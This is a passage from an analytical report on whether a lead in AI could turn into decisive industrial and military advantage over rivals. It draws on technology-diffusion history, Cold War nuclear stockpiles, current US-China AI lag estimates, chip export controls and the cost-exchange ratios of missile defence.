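The largest omission in Binder's main estimate is new technology, which makes his figure too slow. He thinks the assumption of fixed methods would fail within a few doublings, long before minerals ran short, because AI researchers would by then vastly outnumber human ones. Inventions would also give the leader an advantage missing from the estimate, since the follower would not have them at first.

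Binder also omits trade and treats the economy as closed, so every industry the economy needs is already inside it. A real country that lost access to foreign chipmaking equipment or gearboxes would first have to build the missing industries. Its maximum growth rate might then be the same, but the transition would take longer, and replacing imports could use up a large part of a lead.

Permits could slow the leader too. The estimate of four to eight months assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delay and that builders match the fastest construction times on record. Forethought, summarising its interview with Binder, describes annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation. His figures come close to that if regulation only slows projects, since buildings that take two years on average to become useful still allow a doubling time of about 17 months. But no amount of extra investment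 can overcome a rule that forbids a mine, a power line or a robot workforce.

Binder doubts that such bans would last because the factories and profits would go to whoever allowed robots, which is also why he expects rivals to automate. This is plausible over decades, but if the lead is only one or two years, a ban of that length could determine the outcome of the rivalry. Voters and governments also decide how much output to reinvest. In Binder's table, this changes the doubling time more than any engineering assumption except how hard the plants run.

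None of the calculations predicts when the process will begin. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows six indicators proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, among them how easily capital can replace labour, and updates its results monthly. Binder's model suggests that the output of machinery and metals should start to climb steeply years before total output or electricity generation has doubled, which would be a more specific sign to look for.

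## What past technological and industrial leads produced

Several countries have held a lead in technology or production over their rivals, though none has had an economy like the one Binder models. Those leads lasted from a few years to centuries and brought very different amounts of military power.

### How long technologies have taken to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners. On average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention.

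Comin and Hobijn work out when a country adopted a technology from the shape of its growth curve. Use of a technology climbs steeply at first, because each new version adds a lot to the few already in use, and then levels off. A country whose curve is still steep must have started recently, however much of the technology it uses. An earlier version of their paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave a plausible and precise date for about two thirds of the cases with enough data.

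Adoption lags have become much shorter. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years later spread 4.3 years faster, and the trend was about as steep before 1950 as after. The trend can't stay linear, because at that rate a 15-year lag would fall to zero for a technology invented 35 years later.

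Countries also differ in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) distinguishes when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries from how intensively each country then used them. An extract in *Technologies and their diffusion* (2018) gives their average lag as 42 years and puts intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper that adds newer digital and energy technologies, gives a similar lag of 41 years and puts intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. A rival with its first robot factory running may therefore still be far from matching the leader's output.

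These averages probably overstate the lead a country could expect over a major rival. They measure lags from invention, not from the leader's first use, and they include the world's poorest countries. Japan adopted 20th-century inventions about as quickly as the United States did. Hong Kong and Singapore adopted personal computers with a lag of 14 years and the internet with a lag of seven.

Long lags in adopting technology used to reduce followers' incomes surprisingly little. In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of lag lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, because the leading economy grows at roughly that rate. A 45-year lag therefore leaves the leader about 2.5 times as rich per person. If output doubled every year, a seven-year lag would give the leader 128 times the follower's output. The record of diffusion therefore helps the proponents' case if lags stay as long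 as they are now while growth speeds up, but it is far from certain that both would happen.

### Catching up after the Second World War

The best-known cases of catching up come from the decades after 1945. The table, from the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) in *The economics of World War II*, gives income per person in each major power as a percentage of the American level.

| Country | 1950 | 1973 | 1987 |
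|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| France | 55% | 78% | 78% |
| Germany | 45% | 79% | 82% |
| Italy | 36% | 63% | 70% |
| Japan | 20% | 66% | 77% |
| Soviet Union | 30% | 36% | 33% |

Between 1950 and 1973, Germany and Japan each halved its gap with the United States about every 12 or 13 years, measured in logarithms as in the copying equation. That is less than half as fast as the five-year half-life near the middle of Sytsma's range, and more than 20 times slower than the copying in Gan's model. American technology was also improving, so the copying itself must have been faster than this net rate. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, a half-life of about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older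 ones.

Some of the German and Japanese growth was recovery from the war. The leader, the United States, also helped both countries in that it wanted an integrated world economy, and its former enemies rejoined the world market. The Soviet Union kept to its own trading bloc and never rose above 36% in the years Harrison lists. This contrast is consistent with Davidson's claim that trade spreads technology, although central planning could also explain the Soviet result.

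### Britain and the Industrial Revolution

The strongest evidence that a lead can widen is the Industrial Revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest in what historians call the Great Divergence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* raises the question of whether AI could bring a second one. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, which means the ratio has grown by less than 1% a year on average.

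Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output reached only 8% by 1900. Even a huge lead in productivity may not produce a larger economy. In 1938, according to Harrison's figures, the average Briton produced nearly eight times as much as the average Chinese person, but China had almost nine times as many people, so its economy was slightly larger. Britain nevertheless ruled colonies with 454 million inhabitants, nearly ten times its own population. It had conquered them with better ships, guns and organisation while its economy was a small part of the world's. The British Empire is therefore a better precedent for Aschenbrenner's argument about superior technology than for his argument about factories.

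The conquered peoples had no industry of their own to respond with. Britain's lead over countries that did industrialise was much less durable. The United States overtook it in total output in the 1870s, roughly a century after the Industrial Revolution began. By 1938, the American economy was 2.8 times the size of Britain's, and the German and Soviet economies were also larger. These countries had more people and land, and once they had the technology, their size outweighed Britain's early start. Japan started further behind. Comin and Hobijn put its income per person in 1870 at 42% of the average for today's rich countries, and it reached Britain's level only around 1980.

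### The atomic monopoly

Nuclear weapons are the closest test of the claim, because the United States had them first, the Soviet Union had a far smaller economy, and both thought the technology was decisive. The table gives the date of each country's first nuclear test.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years, US first |
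| Thermonuclear bomb, counting the first Soviet device | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months, US first |
| Thermonuclear bomb, counting only the two-stage design | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years, US first |
| Intercontinental missile, full range | November 1958 | August 1957 | 15 months, USSR first |

The interval between the American and Soviet thermonuclear bombs depends on what counts as one. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say both countries had one by 1953. But the Soviet device of that year got only part of its energy from fusion and, unlike the two-stage bomb, could not be scaled up without limit.

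By Harrison's figures, the Soviet economy in 1945 was less than a quarter the size of the American one. The Soviet Union had also lost about a quarter of its physical wealth and nearly a fifth of its working population in the war. It still copied the fission bomb in only four years, with some help from espionage, and was the first to fly an intercontinental missile.

The United States' four-year nuclear monopoly was not long enough for it to impose terms on a rival, mainly because it had so few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists year-end totals of 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The 13 bombs of 1947 had an average yield of 20 kilotons, about the same as the Nagasaki bomb.

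The bombs were also hard to deliver. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists every strategic warhead under bombers through 1958, and the first six on long-range missiles in 1959. The bombers of the 1940s needed bases near the Soviet Union and would have had to fly through its air defences. In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut the country's industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by themselves make it surrender.

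The United States could have built a larger force sooner, but only by keeping up something like its wartime effort. Its military spending fell from 42% of national income in 1944 to less than 5% by 1948, and voters wanted the troops home. The Truman administration proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The administration never came close to attacking the Soviet Union, a recent ally, to stop it from building a bomb.

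The US nuclear stockpile doubled about every eight months from the end of 1946 to the end of 1949, a pace within the range that Binder and others project for automated industry. But it started from only nine bombs, so the United States was still building its nuclear force when its monopoly ended in 1949. The stockpile did not pass 1,000 bombs until 1953.

An automated arms industry could complete that build-up faster, and a government that set out to dominate its rival would presumably try harder than Truman's did. The episode is therefore better evidence about a leading country that behaves as the United States did in the 1940s than about one that commits its whole economy to the contest.

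### Parity from a smaller economy

American warheads then outnumbered Soviet ones for almost three decades. The Soviet figures below are outside estimates because Moscow has released very little about the size of its stockpile (Kristensen and Norris 2013, *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*).

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 | 60 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 | 12 |
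| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 | 12 |
| 1965 | 31,149 | 6,129 | 5.1 |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 | 2.2 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | 23,368 | 30,062 | 0.8 |

At first the ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell, even though the Soviet Union was falling further behind in time. The Soviet stockpile of 200 warheads in 1955 matched the American stockpile of almost six years earlier, and the Soviet stockpile in 1965 matched the American one of nearly eight years earlier. The ratio fell because American growth slowed. By the early 1950s, the American stockpile was doubling about every 20 months instead of every eight months, so each year of lead produced a smaller ratio.

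The American stockpile later peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains it. The Soviet Union passed the United States in 1978 and reached 45,000 warheads by 1986, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists figures in The Moscow Times' *Russia Overtakes US in Nuclear Warhead Deployment*. This matches the case with a ceiling, where the follower catches up once the leader stops growing. But the United States chose its ceiling, since McNamara already thought American forces were more than adequate.

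By Harrison's figures, Soviet output per person was 36% of the American level in 1973 and 33% in 1987. The Soviet population was about a sixth larger, so the American economy was about two and a half times the size of the Soviet one. Kristensen and Norris estimate that by 2013 the United States had built more than 66,500 warheads and the Soviet Union and Russia about 55,000, a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. The Soviet Union made up for its smaller economy by giving a larger share of its output to the military.

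A follower doesn't need parity. In 2013, before its present build-up, China had about 250 warheads, while the United States had about 4,650 in its military stockpile.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, argues that the American economic advantage sustained an arms race that strained the Soviet Union and contributed to its collapse. A country with such an advantage might therefore outlast a nuclear rival without intercepting any warheads. But the Soviet collapse came 42 years after the first Soviet bomb and left the arsenal intact. Russia still had an estimated 8,500 warheads in 2013.

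### When greater output did win a war

The Second World War is the best evidence that production can decide a conflict between great powers. Harrison argues that production decided the war from 1942 onwards. Before the war, the great powers that made up the Allied side in 1942 had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis. The ratio fell to 2.0 in 1941, after Germany had conquered France, then rose to 3.1 in 1944. The table gives each side's production from 1942 to 1944.

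| Weapon | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles | 22.7 million | 8.5 million | 2.7 |
| Machine guns | 4.2 million | 1.3 million | 3.2 |
| Tanks | 184,000 | 40,000 | 4.7 |
| Combat aircraft | 300,000 | 115,000 | 2.6 |
| Major warships | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 |

For the first two years or more of the Second World War, output mattered less than fighting skill, and Germany and Japan won huge territories from a richer coalition. Once they had failed to win quickly, it became a war of attrition, in which the Allies could replace their losses and the Axis could not. Even so, Britain and the United States built up a three-to-one advantage before they could be sure of beating an enemy whose soldiers and weapons were often better. A leader in AI with better weapons as well as more of them might need a smaller margin.

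GDP was only a rough guide to how many weapons a country could make. In 1942, the Soviet economy was two thirds the size of the German one, and both countries were putting just over 60% of their output into the war. Yet the Soviet Union built nearly four times as many tanks and almost twice as many combat aircraft. Harrison attributes much of the Allied superiority in numbers to mass production of a few standard designs, while German industry was slow to give up craft methods. China had a larger economy than Japan and its colonies in 1938, but it was poor and mostly agricultural, and it disintegrated under attack.

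Shulman cites American arms production as a precedent for very fast growth. Combat aircraft output tripled between 1942 and 1944, doubling about every 15 months. But the economy as a whole grew by only about 12% a year from 1940 to 1944, fast enough to double in six years. Most of the increase in weapons came from moving resources out of civilian use, as military spending rose from 2% of national income to 42%. A country can make this shift only once, and its rival can also make it.

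World War II is a poor guide to overcoming a nuclear arsenal because the Allies' industrial advantage worked through attrition. The Allies could replace thousands of lost tanks and aircraft, and a surviving German bomber could do only limited damage. Against nuclear weapons, an attacker that destroys 99% of the enemy's force may still lose several cities. Even with three-to-one superiority, the Allies took about three years to wear down the Axis, and a nuclear-armed government facing defeat could retaliate at any point in such a period.

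### Growth and copying at machine speed

None of these countries grew nearly as fast as proponents expect automated industry to grow. The economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan grew about 6% per person a year between 1960 and 1995, doubling every 12 years, which Comin and Hobijn call "miraculous". No whole economy has doubled within about a year, though the numbers of some individual products, such as atomic bombs and combat aircraft, have.

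No leading country has tried to stop all its technology from spreading, but the United States did try with the atomic bomb. A 1946 law ended nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb. The Soviet Union still tested its own in 1949, only four years after the first American test, and Britain followed in 1952. A whole economy is harder to guard than one weapons programme, but the American government of the 1940s had none of the AI that Kokotajlo expects to stop leaks and outpace copying.

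*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that missiles, multiple warheads and thermonuclear bombs arrived slowly enough during the Cold War for each side to protect its ability to retaliate before the other could exploit the change. AI would bring such advances much closer together. The essay concludes that a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which is valuable only if the state can use it to develop AI. It considers an American attempt to overcome China's deterrent "probably not" feasible because China has its own AI, and it considers Russia much more exposed. The Soviet record fits the judgement about China, because the Soviet Union held out by building its own bombs, missiles and submarines. A rival with no AI industry would lack the equivalent ability.

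How useful past lags are as a guide depends on whether copying would speed up along with growth. Suppose the leader's output doubles every year and its rival again takes four years to follow, because people still have to train staff, test machines and build the first plants at the old pace. The leader would then have 16 times the rival's output. If AI sped up copying as much as growth, the leader would be only 13% ahead, the same lead that four years gives in an economy growing at 3% a year. Kokotajlo expects an outcome closer to the first case, and Davidson one closer to the second. Historical leads can't settle the question, because humans have always done both the inventing and the copying.

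## How far ahead the AI leaders are today, and who has the factories

In late 2026, American companies lead in AI by several months, while China has the larger manufacturing industry.

### The lead in AI, in months

Most measurements of the lead compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. This is a rough stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because Chinese companies make the best open models and American companies make the best closed ones. The main estimates come from Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

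| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

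Epoch found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. It compared them on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in only 5% of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model to have a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, less than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

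The average gap in the index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or eight months, depending on how "lag" is defined.

Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the gap may be overstated, since outside companies that host Chinese models may run them badly.

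The second reason is that Epoch can only count models with enough public results, and leading American companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before anyone else can test it, its lead is three months longer than the comparison shows, unless its rival does the same. The argument that AI will speed up its own development depends on these internal models.

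AISI's estimate covers only hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, so it had narrowed, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

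A single release can greatly change impressions of the American lead. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an assumed lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. The British and American institutes then tested K3's hacking ability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the results. On 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the leading American models scored 76.2% and gained full control in 20 cases, while K3 scored 32.2% and never gained full control. CAISI cautions that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rests on this one benchmark.

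The latest comparisons of American and Chinese AI conflict on whether the gap is narrowing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites an October report by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 15% earlier in the year. But the scores were 81.1 and 83.4, and a small difference near the top of a scale is hard to convert into months. Tom's Hardware's more recent *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the leading American model 65 points and the leading Chinese one 47 on a different index. It projects that tighter American controls could increase China's lag from the current three to six months to nine months. Most measured lags are between four and eight months.

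### How followers copy

Published research is the most open channel through which AI knowledge spreads. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a US congressional committee that copying American models can't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese laboratories publish innovations of their own. By his account, Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. A country with that much expertise can understand published research and improve on it.

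A second channel is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to one model and trains another on the answers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that many companies do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. By choosing the questions, a developer can target particular skills in a rival's model. According to Fudan University (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

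Estimates of how much distillation helps vary. 80,000 Hours cites a finding by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It says most distillation is a fairly harmless way of cleaning up training data, and the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

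Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at hacking. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from an Anthropic model, and The Decoder suggests that this explains the gap. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. The explanation is plausible, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put little effort into hacking.

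Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be faster than distillation because the thief would have the finished model at once, however far behind it had been. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and couldn't learn from the weights alone how to train the next one. Staff hired from a leading developer would bring that kind of knowledge, including which experiments failed. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work.

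### Chips and secrecy

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. On computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind, but its models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. 80,000 Hours adds that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

These figures are consistent if the lag depends on the number of doublings between the two countries' computing power. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Quadrupling China's chips would remove two of the four and cut the lag to six and a half months. The calculation also gives a rough idea of what would happen if distillation stopped completely, with the lag moving back towards 13 months. (80,000 Hours uses the figures to argue that the United States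 can afford to slow down, and they are estimates from several sources.)

The gap in chip production is even larger, at about 50 to 1. Since 2019, American and Dutch rules have kept China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also cut off the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next AI chip will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

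China makes up part of the difference with American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies have bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. The largest channel is renting chips in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data in their suitcases, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and bring the model home.

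A new American rule restricts such rentals. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced it on 15 November (BIS, 2026), and it took effect four days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. It was still too early to judge the rule's full effect when Tom's Hardware relayed reports that Zhipu had delayed releases for lack of chips and that data centres in the region had spare capacity.

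American companies are also becoming more secretive. They hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to anyone trying to copy them, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October. But Anthropic argues that the main limit on Chinese laboratories is computing power. Spending suggests that they have much less of it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and Minimax combined.

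### Who has the factories

China's advantage in physical industry is well established, but its size depends on the measure. By World Bank figures for recent years, China accounts for about 28% of the value added by manufacturing worldwide, and the United States for about 17%. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, including 295,000 in China and 34,000 in the United States. Chinese companies made the large majority of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots built in 2025.

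China's industry produces 1.6 times as much value added as America's, and installs nearly nine times as many new robots. Neither figure is a perfect measure of the capacity to build an automated economy. Value added includes food and medicines, and it understates physical output in a country with lower prices. Robot installations show how quickly factories are automating, but some of the robots come from foreign suppliers, and most factory work in both countries still doesn't involve a robot.

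S is the ratio of starting sizes in the output-ratio formula. If the United States leads, S is about 0.6 by value added and 0.12 by robot installations. The table shows American output divided by Chinese output once both countries have automated, assuming the lead in AI becomes an equally long lead in automated industry. The 13-month row uses the lag that computing power alone would imply.

| American lead | S = 0.6, output doubles yearly | S = 0.6, doubles every 3 months | S = 0.12, doubles yearly | S = 0.12, doubles every 3 months |
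|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 7 months | 0.9 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| 13 months | 1.3 | 12 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

If industrial output doubles every year, a seven-month lead still leaves the United States producing less than China on either measure. To match China, the United States would need a lead of almost nine months if S is 0.6, and about three years if S is 0.12. If output doubled every three months, it would need a little over two months and about nine months, respectively.

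Allies would improve the American position, because the United States, the European Union and Japan together have a larger share of world manufacturing than China. S would strongly favour the United States against Russia, the other major nuclear rival. China's larger industrial base is an obstacle specifically to overcoming China's arsenal.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

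The table favors the United States because a lead in AI may not become an equal lead in factories. With the building times that Denain and Rivière estimated, China would open its first new factory at least eight months before the United States, even if the United States were seven months ahead in robot software. If China were nine months ahead, with 1.6 times America's industrial base and output doubling every year, it would end up with about 2.8 times America's output. The United States could avoid some of the delay by using factories in allied countries.

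In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill ask whether authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

This could happen through investment. A government that faces no elections may find it easier to hold down consumption and put nearly everything into new factories. On Binder's doubling times, if China reinvested all its output and the United States only half, a United States with a seven-month lead would have about three quarters of China's output when China started, and about a fifth five years later. A democracy could choose to invest that heavily too, as the United States did during the Second World War, so the advantage isn't certain.

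China would also need AI good enough to run the factories, and some evidence suggests it wouldn't wait long. Epoch tested models on reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a task close to guiding a human worker through a job. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. If AI begins by directing human workers, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a country with more factory workers could use it on a larger scale. But running millions of robots takes chips as well as motors and steel, so computing power might hold China back, to an extent that depends on how much computing each robot needs.

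Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could give a country a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes about 30 years to double. But China's manufacturing output is already 1.6 times America's, and its weapons are not decades ahead. A larger economy would gain such a lead only if it turned its size into more research and kept the results from spreading.

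### Why today's lag may not carry over

A four-month lead gives the leader about 1% more output than its rival at today's growth of 3% a year, but 16 times as much if output doubles every month.

The lag could also change once AI does most AI research. If progress became ten times as fast and Chinese models stayed four months behind, the gap in ability would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. If the gap in ability stayed the same instead, the lag would shrink to about 12 days. Kokotajlo at first confused these two cases, and measurements of today's lag can't show which is more likely.

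Copying would have to become much faster for the lag to shrink that far. Alibaba's alleged distillation campaign lasted three months. If American models improved at ten times today's speed, they would make two and a half years' worth of today's progress in that time. An American company could also keep its best models for its own research so that rivals couldn't query them, but it would lose the income from selling access, which helps pay for its chips. The American advantage in computing power would also matter more, because a country with 16 times as many chips could run many more AI systems as researchers.

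scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that published gaps usually look backward, like Gan's calendar lag. Estimating the catch-up time requires a forecast of each side's chips, talent and help from its own AI. If it is twice the lag, as in Gan's main case, a Chinese laboratory now six months behind would need a year to match today's American models.

For industry, the relevant lag is how long after the leading country the follower gets AI that can run its factories. A fast software explosion just before the leader reaches that point could leave the follower far behind in ability but only a few months behind in time. On Binder's schedule, industry grows slowly at first, so the leader's industry would have grown very little by the time the follower got good enough AI a few months later.

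## What it costs to stop one more warhead

A leader's extra output helps against a nuclear rival only if the leader can add defences faster than the rival can add warheads. How much extra output this takes depends on the marginal cost-exchange ratio, c, which is the leader's cost to offset one more warhead divided by the rival's cost to add it.

### Nitze's test

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this ratio a condition of American policy. Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against Soviet missiles, in 1983. In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Nitze said the shield had to be feasible, able to survive an attack on itself, and cost-effective at the margin (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The last condition meant that adding defences had to be so cheap that the other side would have "no incentive to add additional offensive capability"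 (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

A shield passes this last test if c is below 1. If c is above 1, the rival can restore its deterrent for less than the leader spent weakening it. Field and Spergel (1986), in *Cost of space-based laser ballistic missile defense*, applied the test to lasers in orbit. They used the lowest plausible costs for the defence and the highest for the missiles, and c was still well above 1.

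Supporters of missile defence have never liked Nitze's test. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, sees some merit in the suspicion that Nitze hoped to trade SDI away for Soviet concessions. Another objection is economic. A city is worth far more than a warhead or an interceptor, so a rich enough country might sensibly pay ten dollars to cancel one dollar of an attacker's spending. Nitze was thinking about two superpowers that could each afford an arms race. Proponents of a decisive production lead expect the leader to be so much richer that it could win even if its defences failed his test.

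### An American shield at today's prices

The most detailed recent cost estimates are for Golden Dome, the shield against missiles from any country that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The government has not published its design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) devised a system that would broadly meet the order's aims. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

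Of that, $743 billion would pay for satellites that carry interceptors, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes CBO's reasoning. The interceptors would have to reach a missile within three to five minutes of launch, while its engines are still burning. This requires low orbits, where satellites can't stay above one place, so CBO estimates that the system would need 7,800 of them to keep about 20 within reach of a launch area, enough to fire twice at each of ten missiles. Air drag brings each satellite down after about five years, so maintaining 7,800 for 20 years would take about 30,000 in total, at an average of $22 million each.

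This works out at $74 billion for each missile that the satellites can engage at once. In *Dome of Delusion* (2025), Igor Moric, a researcher at Princeton, estimates that an intercontinental missile would cost Russia or China about $42 million, including its silo and maintenance. On these figures, the cost ratio c is about 1,800. The ratio would be lower if the launches came hours apart or from distant regions, because the satellites could then stop more than ten missiles, but a rival trying to defeat the shield would launch its missiles together from one region. CBO expects that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the missiles they already have.

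The Pentagon disputes CBO's method. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion. He told lawmakers that outside estimators "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out", according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO replies that his figure seems to cover a shorter period and perhaps fewer items. Guetlein has said that the military won't produce the space interceptors if it can't do so affordably. Without them, the system CBO assessed would cost $448 billion, Defense One (2026) reports.

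Cheaper rockets can't close much of the gap. CBO found in 2025 that lower launch costs had cut earlier estimates for space interceptors by 30% to 40%, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But the 2026 estimate already assumes launches at $500 a kilogram, less than they cost now, which makes launches under 5% of the total. Any large saving would have to come from the satellites. If everything in the orbiting layer cost a hundredth as much and missiles cost the same as today, c would still be about 18.

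### Interceptors on land and at sea

Interceptors based on the ground or on ships are more cost-effective than those in orbit, because they last for decades and aren't out of range most of the time. Moric and Kadyshev (2025), in *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike*, estimated how much the United States would have to spend on such interceptors for each dollar an attacker spends on land-based missiles. They assumed that the technology works, that the enemy can't jam or destroy it, and that it stops 90% of an attack by 500 to 6,000 warheads.

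In their best case for the defence, each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target, and decoys are always distinguished from warheads. The United States then spends 8 times as much as the attacker. In a case they consider more realistic, each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, each missile carries two decoys for every warhead, and the United States spends 70 times as much. Both figures leave out the cost of sensors and of developing the technology.

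A rough calculation with Moric's prices shows where these numbers come from. A $42 million missile carrying five warheads costs $8.4 million per warhead. A ship-based interceptor costs about $60 million, including its launcher and radar.

1. If one interceptor is enough for each warhead, c is 60/8.4, or about 7.
2. If interceptors hit half the time, it takes an average of 3.3 shots at each object to stop 90% of them.
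3. With two decoys alongside each warhead, the defence has three objects to shoot at. So c is 3 × 3.3 × 7.1, or about 70.

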